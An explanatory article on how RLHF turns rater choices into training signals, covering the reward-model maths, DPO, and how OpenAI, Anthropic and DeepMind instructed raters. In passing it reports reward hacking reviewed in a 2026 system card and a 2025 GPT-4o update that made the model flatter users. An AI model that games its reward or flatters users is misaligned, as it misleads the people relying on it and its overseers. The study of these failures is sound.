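# Human feedback as a training signal: how unclear objectives affect what raters teach AI models

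## How does a human judgement become a training signal?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Raters (many papers say annotators or labellers) read two or more answers to the same request and choose the one they find better. Developers collect thousands of these choices, train a separate model to predict them, and then adjust the original model until its answers score well on those predictions. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) popularised the method, which was first used to train simulated robots and to play Atari games without a programmed score.

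After its first training, a language model predicts the next word of web text, which is different from answering a person's question well. Nobody can write a formula for "answers well". *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wants a funny reply. It is very hard to set out criteria for funniness that a computer could maximise, but people can still tell which of two jokes is funnier. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, lists among the method's core intuitions that picking the better answer is far easier than writing a good one.

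A mark of this kind records only the request, the answers and which answer won. It doesn't record the question the rater had in mind while choosing, which developers often leave vague. Whether that vagueness does any harm depends on how training uses the mark.

### From a choice to a score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions. The models are long out of date, but the account is unusually detailed. OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers to requests. The researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The resulting model then generated between four and nine answers to each request, and a rater ranked them from best to worst. Each ranking contained between six and 36 pairwise comparisons, depending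 on the number of answers. The researchers gathered rankings for about 33,000 requests.

In an invented example, a user who takes blood-pressure tablets asks whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. Answer A tells her that an occasional dose is fine for most people and wishes her a quick recovery. Answer B explains that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and weaken some blood-pressure medicines, asks which tablets she takes, and suggests talking to a pharmacist. A rater who is asked which answer is more helpful clicks A.

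The click goes to train a reward model. This is often a copy of the language model with a new last layer that puts out a single number, written r(A) for answer A. (The number also depends on the request, which the notation leaves out.) To get from numbers to choices, developers need a choice model, a formula for how likely a rater is to pick each answer given the scores. The usual one is the formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

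P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. As A's lead grows, the probability approaches 1 but never reaches it, so an occasional vote for the lower-scoring answer is always possible. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives an estimate of the chance that one beats the other.

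Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices raters actually made come out as probable as possible. Suppose that 100 raters judge the ibuprofen pair and 70 choose A. If the formula gives A a probability p, the probability of the recorded votes is proportional to p^70 × (1 − p)^30, which is largest at p = 0.7. Turning the formula round, the score gap is the logarithm of the odds:

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85

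A 90 to 10 split would give a gap of about 2.2 between the two scores, and an even split would give a gap of zero. Only the gap matters, because adding 10 to both scores leaves every predicted choice the same. A reward of 3 is therefore uninformative without the scores of rival answers to the same request. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scale so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero.

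Two different groups of raters could produce the figure of 0.85. In one, a hundred raters all find the pair close, and each has a 70 per cent chance of choosing A. In the other, 70 raters want brisk reassurance and are sure of A, while 30 want medical caution and are sure of B. A rater's idea of "helpful" is an example of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a judgement but isn't recorded in the training data.

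Developers discard other information on purpose. In the 2017 work on robots and games, raters could call two video clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or say they could not compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. In Anthropic's early work with language models, raters used an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other. Lambert notes that the developers still reduced these grades to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

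Real datasets also spread their votes over many thousands of requests instead of collecting a hundred on one pair, and the reward model has to generalise from them. To test this, Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward model predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for raters it had learned from. Two raters agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time. So the model had learned something that the raters shared, and it predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would. Two raters drawn from the invented hundred would agree only 58 per cent of the time, which makes the ibuprofen pair harder than the average one. These figures don't show why raters disagree on more than a quarter of pairs, because a careless click and a different understanding of the task look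 the same in the data.

### From a score to a changed model

Once the reward model is ready, the language model writes answers to a set of requests (about 31,000 for InstructGPT). The reward model scores these answers in place of human raters, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Developers can later collect new human comparisons of the improved model's answers, train a new reward model and repeat the process.

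Maximising the score alone would be reckless, because a reward model gives reliable scores only for text similar to the text it learned from. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model, and maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over answers that the new model writes, of the logarithm of each answer's probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. It is zero when the two models are identical. The developers choose β; a large value keeps the model near its starting point, and a small one gives the reward model more influence. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, say the penalty also keeps the answers varied where the model might otherwise settle on a single high-scoring reply.

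This maximisation has an exact solution. Take the probability of each possible answer y under the starting model, p₀(y), multiply it by exp(r(y)/β), and divide everything by a constant Z so that the probabilities again add up to 1:

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The result is well known, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this expression for the reward in the objective cancels the p₀ terms and leaves β ln Z, a constant, minus β times the divergence between the model in training and p*. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the trained model equals p*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) offers another interpretation of the formula, in which the starting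 model is the prior belief and the reward is the evidence that updates it.

How hard does training lean on a score gap? Suppose, to keep the sums easy, that the model can give only answers A and B to the ibuprofen question. Training then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.85/β), with these results:

| Share of answer A before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.5 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
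| 50% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 2.3% | 5.2% | 98% |

If the starting model gives answers A and B equally often and β = 1, the trained model gives A exactly as often as the raters chose it. With β = 0.1, a 70 to 30 split among the raters leads the model to give A almost every time, and A becomes the dominant answer even if the starting model gave it only once in a hundred tries. Users then rarely see B, which a doctor might have preferred, even though it received 30 votes. These values of β are only illustrations, but a smaller penalty always lets a modest majority among the raters shift the model further towards its preferred answer. The trained model never gives an answer that the starting model would never give, however high that answer's score.

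Nobody calculates the solution directly for a real language model, because Z is a sum over every text that the model could write. PPO approaches it by trial and error. Rafailov and colleagues developed direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims for the same solution without a separate reward model. They start from the rearranged line in the proof, where the reward equals β ln(p*(y)/p₀(y)) plus β ln Z. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z cancels because it is the same for both answers to a request. The score gap becomes β × [ln(p(A)/p₀(A)) − ln(p(B)/p₀(B))], where the only probabilities are those that the language model and its starting version assign. Developers can therefore train the language model directly on the raters' choices. Each step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with a stronger adjustment for pairs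 that the model still has in the wrong order. For the ibuprofen pair, training would settle where the expression equals 0.85, as before. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did better than PPO at controlling sentiment and at least as well at summarising and single-turn dialogue. It is also much simpler to run. However, DPO still relies on the Bradley–Terry formula, so it makes all the same assumptions about raters that the formula does.

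### Three meanings of "objective"

Writers on RLHF use the word "objective" loosely, and the ibuprofen pair shows why it needs splitting up.

The *intended objective* is what the developers want the model to learn. Suppose they want medical answers to enable the user to make a safe decision. Answer B is better by that standard, because the safety of ibuprofen depends on which tablets she takes and on her health, and answer A includes no questions about either.

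The *rater's reading* is the question the rater thinks they are answering. A rater without medical training might read "more helpful" as "which reply would I be happier to get?" Answer A is short, clear and kind, so the rater picks it. The rater has answered carefully and honestly, but the developers meant to ask a different question.

The *assumed objective* is what the training algorithm takes the judgements to measure. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the assumption that a human reward function underlies the feedback and governs what people choose. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this function becomes a single scale of helpfulness, shared by everybody, on which A scores 0.85 higher than B. The votes for B then count as random departures from that scale, even if the people who cast them were applying the developers' own standard. The language model learns to score highly on this scale,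 which matches neither the safe decision the developers wanted nor the pleasant reply the rater had in mind.

In the InstructGPT project, raters had not written the requests themselves, so they could misunderstand what a user meant, as Ouyang and colleagues point out. The researchers also prioritised helpfulness during training, but in the final evaluations they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". Doing the same in training, they explained, would have required some difficult design decisions, which they left for later work. So when helping a user risked harm, the training signal favoured helpfulness, even though the researchers cared more about avoiding harm.

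The training signal can drift further from what developers want after raters have voted. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert observes that developers train a reward model to classify preferences accurately, but their goal is a well-behaved language model, and success at the first does not guarantee the second. He adds that a single score has to combine honesty, tone, format and length with the effects of the rater's psychology, culture and even the on-screen interface. Asking raters a clearer question could shorten that list, but one number would still have to represent everything left on it.

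### Human preference data in 2025 and 2026

Human raters no longer supply the whole training signal. When a model solves a mathematics problem or writes code, a program can often check the result and reward the model if it is correct. Another model can also judge replies, usually against written principles, which is known as AI feedback. According to Lambert, developers use preferences when no right answer exists, as when choosing the better of two poems or the clearer of two explanations. Programs now also produce some of the preference pairs. For example, a developer can ask a model to describe the ocean with and without an instruction to use only lower-case letters, then mark the lower-case reply as preferred without asking a rater.

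The laboratories' own documents confirm that people still take part, but give few details. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report released with the model in November 2025, lists both RLHF and reinforcement learning from AI feedback among the training techniques. It adds that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The same words appear in Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). The descriptions of training in these later cards no longer name a method. They state only that post-training, the stage after the model's first large-scale training, aimed at behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character it wants Claude to have. The September card also reviews cases of reward hacking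 in reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly, so scored tasks are clearly part of the training too.

The missing word is not enough to conclude that Anthropic has given up RLHF, and a stock sentence about crowd workers is weak evidence of how much their choices matter. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure for the European Union that covers Claude Opus 5, is better evidence that preference data is used in training. It lists "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" among both the text and the images in the training material. According to the same document, chats may also enter training when users submit feedback through the thumbs and feedback buttons. Anthropic does not disclose whether the preference data came from people or from models, or how much of it there was.

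OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which covers the company's flagship model of September 2026, does not mention preference data, human feedback or reward models. OpenAI reports that it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, and that it and its vendors create data for a wide variety of tasks, some of it with experienced professionals. Either category could include human comparisons. The disclosure form has questions about the sources of data but none about human judgements, so the omission is weak evidence about OpenAI's practice. In its safety overview of the model, OpenAI attributes part of Astra's better alignment to "our grading during reinforcement learning", which could cover grading by people, models or automatic checks.

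Spending by AI companies is some further evidence that human judgement is still worth paying for. Lambert puts the cost of a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. He expects buyers to throw out much of the early batches while they and the vendor work out what they are asking for. But he writes that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Outsiders can read documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, but they cannot trace how such a document affects the instructions, the raters' choices and finally the released model. Lambert calls the last step, from data to behaviour, "largely unaudited".

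## What are raters told to judge, and whose standard should they apply?

Raters receive instructions on what to look for before they compare the two ibuprofen answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind each described their instructions in 2022. The instructions they described differ so much that the same careful rater could choose answer A at Anthropic and answer B at OpenAI.

### InstructGPT: definitions and an order of priority

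Ouyang and colleagues published part of the instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluations. Raters had to check that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, and the researchers defined each term with examples. A helpful output follows the user's intention by answering the question they meant to ask, clearly and without rambling. A truthful output is accurate and doesn't mislead. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the model should correct the premise instead of replying that the matter is unclear. A harmless output causes no physical, psychological or social harm, which includes harm from "bad real-world advice".

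These goals can conflict, so the researchers told raters to favour the more truthful and harmless output in most cases. Raters could choose the other output only if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was outside "high stakes" areas such as loans, therapy, and medical or legal advice. The ibuprofen question is medical, so a rater who saw the danger in answer A should have ranked B first. In training, however, helpfulness came first, so a rater who found A more helpful was right to choose it.

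The researchers changed the instructions during the project as they fixed confusing passages and worked out what they wanted to measure. At first they asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful". They dropped the question because it made raters speculate too much about how people would use the output, and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrated a protected class or contained violent content.

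OpenAI also chose raters who tended to judge as its researchers did. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked outputs, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels, looking for roughly 75 per cent agreement. They also scored candidates' replies to sensitive requests, with a pass mark of about six out of seven, and asked which cultural groups' sensitive speech the candidates felt able to identify. Once hired, raters could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned the model to their raters' preferences and also to their own, because they wrote the instructions and answered the raters' questions. They did not claim that either group was the right source of preferences.

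### Anthropic: the rater's own idea of helpfulness

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) took nearly the opposite approach. They wanted to test training techniques, so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". Workers chatted with a model about any text-based task. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate sessions, they tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the *more* harmful reply.

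Because the two kinds of session were separate, workers did not have to weigh one goal against the other. The goals did conflict, since reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance at judging the other.

Bai and colleagues gave the workers some guidance, telling them that "lying isn't helpful". They did not expect much fact-checking, and found that workers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work. They decided which workers to keep by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter them by agreement. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 pairs of replies, the two groups agreed about 63 per cent of the time, which the researchers called poor; chance alone would produce 50 per cent agreement.

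### Sparrow: one rule at a time

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes how DeepMind trained Sparrow, a chatbot that answered questions and could search the web for evidence. The researchers thought words like "toxicity" were too ambiguous, so they divided good behaviour into 23 rules. One was "Do not make statements which are threatening." Another banned financial advice but allowed answers to general questions about investment. In each conversation, a participant read one rule, tried to make the model break it, and then reported whether it had. After training, Sparrow broke the rule in 8 per cent of these conversations.

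In a separate task, the researchers also asked raters a general question, which of several possible replies they thought was best. One reward model learned to predict when a reply broke a rule, others learned to predict raters' preferences, and the training combined them. Sparrow's rules also covered medical advice, so if some raters chose answer A as the best reply and others marked it as breaking a rule, the researchers would have a record of both judgements. InstructGPT's raters also ticked boxes for faults such as harmful advice, but its reward model learned only from their rankings.

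Even with rules, a tutorial and comprehension checks, Sparrow's raters sometimes disagreed about whether the model had broken a rule. Glaese and colleagues wrote that raters often lacked the knowledge or context to judge the evidence, and that some requirements remained ambiguous. For example, two people could easily disagree about whether an answer to a general question about investment counts as financial advice.

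### What developers have published since 2025

Some research projects still publish detailed guidelines. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which studies models that handle more than text, had raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 and ignore safety and moral responsibility. Under that guideline, a rater could mark answer A down for leaving out information about blood pressure, but not for putting the user at risk. The scoring scale was still ambiguous despite its detail. An answer without "critical detail" earned a 1, while one "lacking depth and detailed content" earned a 0, and many answers fit both descriptions.

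The leading companies have disclosed much less. The phrase "preference selection" in Anthropic's system cards doesn't indicate what standard its crowd workers apply. Long instructions do exist, since Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists "highly detailed data instructions" among the demands of collecting preferences. Developers often work with raters through specialist vendors, and Lambert calls this work one of the most opaque parts of the process.

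The thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply comes with no instructions. Users know what they wanted from the reply, while hired raters often have to guess. But a user might click because the answer was correct, because it was funny, or because they enjoyed having the chatbot agree with them. OpenAI used such clicks in a 2025 update to GPT-4o that caused the model to flatter its users.

D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?*, argue that RLHF combines two older practices, surveys and content moderation. Developers choose respondents, ask them questions and pool their answers, and the result determines which outputs a model may produce. They studied OpenAI's technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards to see how the company's reasons for its design choices had changed. They find RLHF weak by the standards of survey research on whether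 the questions measure what they are meant to measure, whose opinions the raters represent, and how developers combine and interpret the answers. They also argue that RLHF, as a form of moderation, builds rules so deeply into a system that outsiders struggle to examine them. They conclude that companies disclose too little for anyone to judge how well a released model serves people with different values.

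D'Alonzo and colleagues also describe RLHF as developers telling raters beforehand what "good" means, then filtering out or merging their disagreements. This is a fair description of InstructGPT, which had definitions and a 75 per cent pass mark. It fits Anthropic's 2022 project less well, because the workers mostly defined the words themselves and nobody removed them for disagreeing.

### Three roles for a rater

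The companies gave different instructions partly because they wanted different things from their raters. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles a rater can play and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind. For example, a rater might be asked "Is answer A harmful?" about the short, friendly reply on ibuprofen.

In the role of *extension*, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. Raters should answer as the designers would, and the designers lose nothing by overruling them. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category, along with earlier OpenAI work. In 2019, OpenAI researchers taught raters a task partly through about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves. In 2020, OpenAI researchers wanted summaries that were as good as possible "according to our judgments".

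When raters serve as *evidence*, they know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether ibuprofen is dangerous with certain tablets, or what the wider community thinks of answers like A. Designers who ignore a pharmacist's warning because they like the answer are being irrational.

Raters have *authority* when they have a right to help decide how the system behaves. Coyne doesn't think a single rater has this right. A random, representative group, which he compares to a small legislature, might have it if the developers agree to be bound by its decisions. The developers would then have a reason to follow a decision even if they thought it mistaken. He sees raters in this role in "jury learning", a 2022 method in which developers choose which groups of raters decide, and in what proportions.

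Each role leads to different choices about recruiting raters, wording the question, checking the answers and combining them. The table applies Coyne's advice to answer A, with questions adapted from his samples.

| Role | Recruit | Ask | Check against | Pool as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Does answer A break our policy on medical advice?" | The designers' own labels; other raters | Usually one verdict |
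| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | "Given what you know, could answer A hurt this user?" | Other raters | Usually one verdict |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | "Would most people call answer A harmful?" | Neither | Percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the assistant give answers like A?" | Neither | Whatever is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

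Suppose 30 out of 100 raters call answer A harmful. Designers who want raters to extend the designers' own judgement compare the ratings with their verdict. If they think the answer is harmful, 70 raters got it wrong and may be dropped. Designers who want facts need to know who the 30 are, because if they include all the pharmacists, the majority is probably mistaken. If the designers are measuring public opinion, no rater is wrong, and the result is 30 per cent. If the raters have the authority to decide, the 70 settle the matter, at least where majority rule is fair.

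Pooling also affects the reward model. If 70% of raters prefer A and 30% prefer B, the Bradley–Terry formula gives a score gap of 0.85. If developers record only the majority's choice, the data look the same as a unanimous vote. No gap then fits best, because a larger one always fits the data slightly better.

A rater can sometimes play more than one role. Coyne rules out combining authority with extension, since designers cannot give a group independence and also remove members who disagree with them. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, unless the designers only want raters to find out the facts or the community's opinion. Authority and evidence are easier to combine. For example, people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to get the facts right and because jurors are chosen at random.

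Coyne advises splitting broad values into parts and giving each part a suitable process. Experts would judge whether a dose is correct, a sample of the community would judge what is offensive, and the company would mostly choose the model's tone. For political controversies he recommends authority, which means letting a representative group decide. His example is whether a model should state who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer but thinks refusing raises issues of democratic legitimacy. That is hard to accept, since the group could then vote to have the model withhold a plain fact.

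After the values are split, developers still have to weigh the parts against each other. Coyne replies that a single process already weighs them implicitly, and that developers can ask which role should decide the weights. That doesn't solve the problem, because developers must then settle who decides, but it would at least require somebody to choose the weights openly.

### When the roles conflict

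Coyne describes three ways a project can go wrong by confusing the roles. He calls the first *self-defeat*, when parts of a project work against each other. For instance, a company that wants to learn a community's standards would defeat itself by dismissing everyone who disagrees with its designers.

Coyne finds minor cases at OpenAI and Anthropic, but neither is convincing. He objects that OpenAI tested candidates on sensitive speech, which looks like a search for independent evidence in a project built on extending the researchers' own judgement. But the researchers marked the flagging test against their own labels, as extension requires. They did ask candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could identify, because they wanted raters who were sensitive to different groups' preferences. That seems to fall under the exception Coyne allows for designers who want to track other people's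 views. He also says that a Slack channel for discussing hard cases at Anthropic diluted the workers' own judgement. Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and to hear about problems. Workers may have discussed hard cases there too, but the researchers don't mention it.

Sparrow is also hard to classify. Coyne treats it as an evidence project because whether a model broke a rule looks objective. But DeepMind's researchers wrote the rules, with a legal expert's help on those about advice. Coyne points out that when developers write specific principles for a model to apply, the principles reflect some of the developers' preferences. The same is surely true of rules written for people, so Sparrow's raters were partly applying DeepMind's preferences.

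*Fragmentation* happens when the instructions don't settle on a role and raters each choose their own. Coyne's example is the sentence in which OpenAI told raters to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A rater could apply company policy, a personal view or the community's standards, and might not notice having made a choice. His quotation leaves out the definitions and priorities that follow, but the full instructions still support his point. The definitions didn't specify whose judgement should count, and other parts of the instructions required different kinds of judgement. For borderline cases, the researchers told raters to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is a matter of personal taste. When two similarly helpful outputs were harmful in different ways, raters had to decide which was more likely to hurt an end user, which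 is a question of fact. In a separate test, the middle score for toxicity covered text that "could be considered toxic by some people", so raters had to guess what others would think.

The third failure, *misattribution*, occurs when a company's public account of its process doesn't match the process. Coyne worries most about this failure because it obscures who is responsible. A company could announce that independent raters had decided what its model may say, after choosing raters who tended to agree with it and correcting them when they didn't. It would keep control while appearing to share the blame. InstructGPT's researchers avoided this by stating that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences. Outsiders can seldom check such a claim about today's models without the instructions and selection tests, which is a practical reason for the disclosure that D'Alonzo and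 colleagues call for.

### Do vague instructions explain disagreement?

Coyne suggests that fragmentation may partly explain why raters so often disagree. He offers no test of this, and the published figures are mixed evidence. In its favour, agreement was higher in OpenAI's project, which spelled out the criteria (about 73 per cent), than in Anthropic's, which left them open (about 63 per cent). But Anthropic measured agreement between researchers and workers, while OpenAI measured it among raters chosen because they agreed with its researchers. The conversations also differed.

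Other results count against him. Raters whom Ouyang and colleagues hired without the screening test agreed with one another 77.3 per cent of the time, more often than the screened raters did. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, even the researchers agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time, although they had set the objective themselves and could hardly have been confused about whose standard to apply. Chaudhari and colleagues also note that agreement can remain low after developers have screened raters for it.

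OpenAI also asked its raters whether the instructions had made their job clear. All 19 who replied agreed, 11 of them strongly. This is limited evidence that they understood the instructions the same way, because two people can each find an instruction clear and still interpret it differently.

An agreement rate alone cannot settle the matter, as some invented numbers show. Suppose first that all raters understand the question in the same way, and each gives the answer that this reading supports 84 per cent of the time. Two raters agree when both give that answer or both miss it:

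0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73

Now suppose that the raters are more careful and follow their own reading 90 per cent of the time, but half of them read the question one way and half another. Two raters with the same reading agree on 82 per cent of pairs. If they have different readings, and the readings favour different answers, they agree only 18 per cent of the time. Let d be the share of pairs on which the readings favour different answers. Two raters picked at random have different readings half the time, so the overall agreement is

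0.82 − 0.5 × d × (0.82 − 0.18) = 0.82 − 0.32d

When d is 0.29, agreement is also about 73 per cent. A clearer question would raise agreement to 82 per cent in the second group but would not change it in the first.

To test Coyne's claim, researchers could have raters judge the same AI answers, randomly giving some raters the bare question "Is this harmful?" and others one of the four questions in the table. If he is right, raters with the same specific question should agree more than those with the bare one. It would not be enough to show that the wording changes people's answers, as survey researchers have often done, because answers can change without coming closer together. Some disagreement might remain whatever the wording, because people also answer questions on which they have no real opinion, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

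### The case for leaving the criteria open

Developers may have good reasons not to define their terms. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to be most useful where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to put into rules. If the researchers could write down everything that makes an answer helpful, they would need raters less. A definition might also exclude the judgements they hoped to collect.

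Explicit criteria can also have side effects. OpenAI told its raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged unnecessarily. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict the result accurately.

Anthropic's workers had a further advantage because they wrote their own requests. When a worker asks for help with a letter, which reply is more helpful depends partly on what that worker wanted, and the worker knows that best. The advantage is smaller for medical questions, where users may not know which reply would keep them safe. OpenAI's raters mostly judged other people's requests, so they usually lacked this advantage.

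It is also arguably unfair for a small group of researchers to define "harmful" for a widely used model, because they impose their view on many people. Screening raters for agreement makes this worse by removing the people most likely to disagree. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) criticise developers who reduce label quality to performance thresholds. They argue that the make-up of the labelling group affects what the resulting model treats as morally and socially acceptable, and that socially sensitive judgements need knowledge of context that a threshold ignores. Coyne adds that people are often best placed to recognise harms that would affect them. A group needs a wide range of members to find such harms, even if its proportions don't match the population's.

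Bai and colleagues also hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". Its mathematical basis is Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites. If each of 11 independent people has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, or about 98 per cent with 101 people. But the theorem assumes that everyone is answering the same question and that it has a right answer. If each person has only a 40 per cent chance of being right, perhaps because most have misunderstood the question, a majority of the 101 is right only about 2 per cent of the time.

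Anthropic's project also had no crowd judging each comparison, because the worker having the conversation chose alone. Any benefit from combining judgments had to come from the reward model, which learned from choices made in many conversations. This seems to have worked to some extent. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had prepared to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model's choices matched the researchers' answers 86 per cent of the time. So workers given hardly any definitions had taught it much of what the researchers meant. In three cases the model was confidently wrong, each time scoring a polished but misleading reply above an admission of ignorance.

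The argument from diversity is harder to apply to this project. When the researchers chose which workers to keep, roughly 20 people had produced about 80 per cent of the data. The researchers selected workers whose conversations were varied and sophisticated. Most of the data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they invited workers based in the United States. They also tried international workers there, but judged their data to be of considerably lower quality. The researchers avoided imposing their own definition of "helpful", but the model learned largely from the definitions of a few prolific workers. A developer who leaves the criteria open for the sake of diversity also needs to recruit diverse raters and prevent a handful of them from supplying most of the judgements.

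## Does the wording of the task change the labels and the model?

Researchers can test whether raters disagree because they are answering different questions by changing the instructions and keeping the items the same. Several teams have done this, mostly with tweets, photographs and online comments. Some also trained models on the resulting labels to see whether the new instructions changed the models too.

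### The rater's opinion or a written standard

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of asking people to label text. A *descriptive* task asks raters for their own view, so the labels work like a survey of opinion. A *prescriptive* task gives raters a standard to apply whether or not they agree with it. A company that wants software to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive ones. In Coyne's terms, raters extend the designers' judgement in a prescriptive task and provide evidence about opinion in a descriptive one.

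As with Coyne's roles, the kind of task determines whether disagreement counts as a fault. Röttger and colleagues complain that dataset creators have mostly not chosen between surveying raters' opinions and having raters apply one standard, so the resulting labels are not reliable for either purpose.

In an experiment to show the difference, 60 people were randomly divided into three groups of 20. Every group marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

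| Group | Question | Guidance | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take. Judging by the descriptive group's figures, chance alone would produce about 67 per cent agreement, because raters used one label far more often than the other. The observed 73.9 per cent is therefore only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement: (0.739 − 0.674)/(1 − 0.674) ≈ 0.20.

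Changing the question from "do you personally feel" to "does this post meet the criteria" did not raise agreement, even with a definition attached. Control raters also tended to disagree about the same posts as the descriptive group. One possible reason is that survey respondents tend not to read instructions or open definitions, especially when they believe they already understand the concept (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024, *Position: Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*). Most people think they know what "hateful" means, and probably what "helpful" means too.

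The detailed guidelines, by contrast, removed most of the disagreement. If carelessness had caused it, longer guidelines should not have helped much, so the raters probably had different ideas of what counts as hate speech, although the guidelines may also have made them concentrate harder. This supports Coyne's suspicion that unclear instructions cause some disagreement. But the experiment was small, and unlike in RLHF, raters judged one post at a time instead of comparing two answers, and Röttger and colleagues did not train a model on the labels. High agreement also shows only that the raters applied the same standard, which could be a bad one.

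### Judging a fact and judging a rule

A developer might try to avoid matters of opinion by asking raters only about facts. If a rule bans large dogs, raters can say which dogs are large, and a program can then apply the rule. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this gives the same result as asking raters directly which dogs break the rule.

They invented four sets of rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for a block of flats and guidelines for online comments. Each had three forbidden features. The pet code, for example, excluded dogs that were large, poorly groomed or aggressive in appearance. For each set, the researchers collected 2,000 photographs or comments and had 20 people judge every item in each version of the task. In the factual version, people said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing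 the rule, and the researchers counted a "yes" to any of them as a violation. In the rule version, people read the code, said whether the item broke it and then marked which features justified their answer. (The researchers call their factual version "descriptive", but they mean something different from Röttger and colleagues, who use the word for tasks that invite personal opinion.)

The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings, even though the two versions should logically match. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. The share of individual items with a statistically significant difference ranged from 3.5 per cent of comments to 37.8 per cent of meals. The share was 63 per cent among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed with the rest.

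Part of the gap could be an artefact of the method. A rater who answers three questions has three chances to say "yes" by mistake. If the chance of a mistake is 5 per cent per question, an item with none of the features has a 14 per cent chance of being labelled a violation. But this can't be the whole explanation, because people in the factual version were also more likely to say "yes" to 11 of the 12 individual features.

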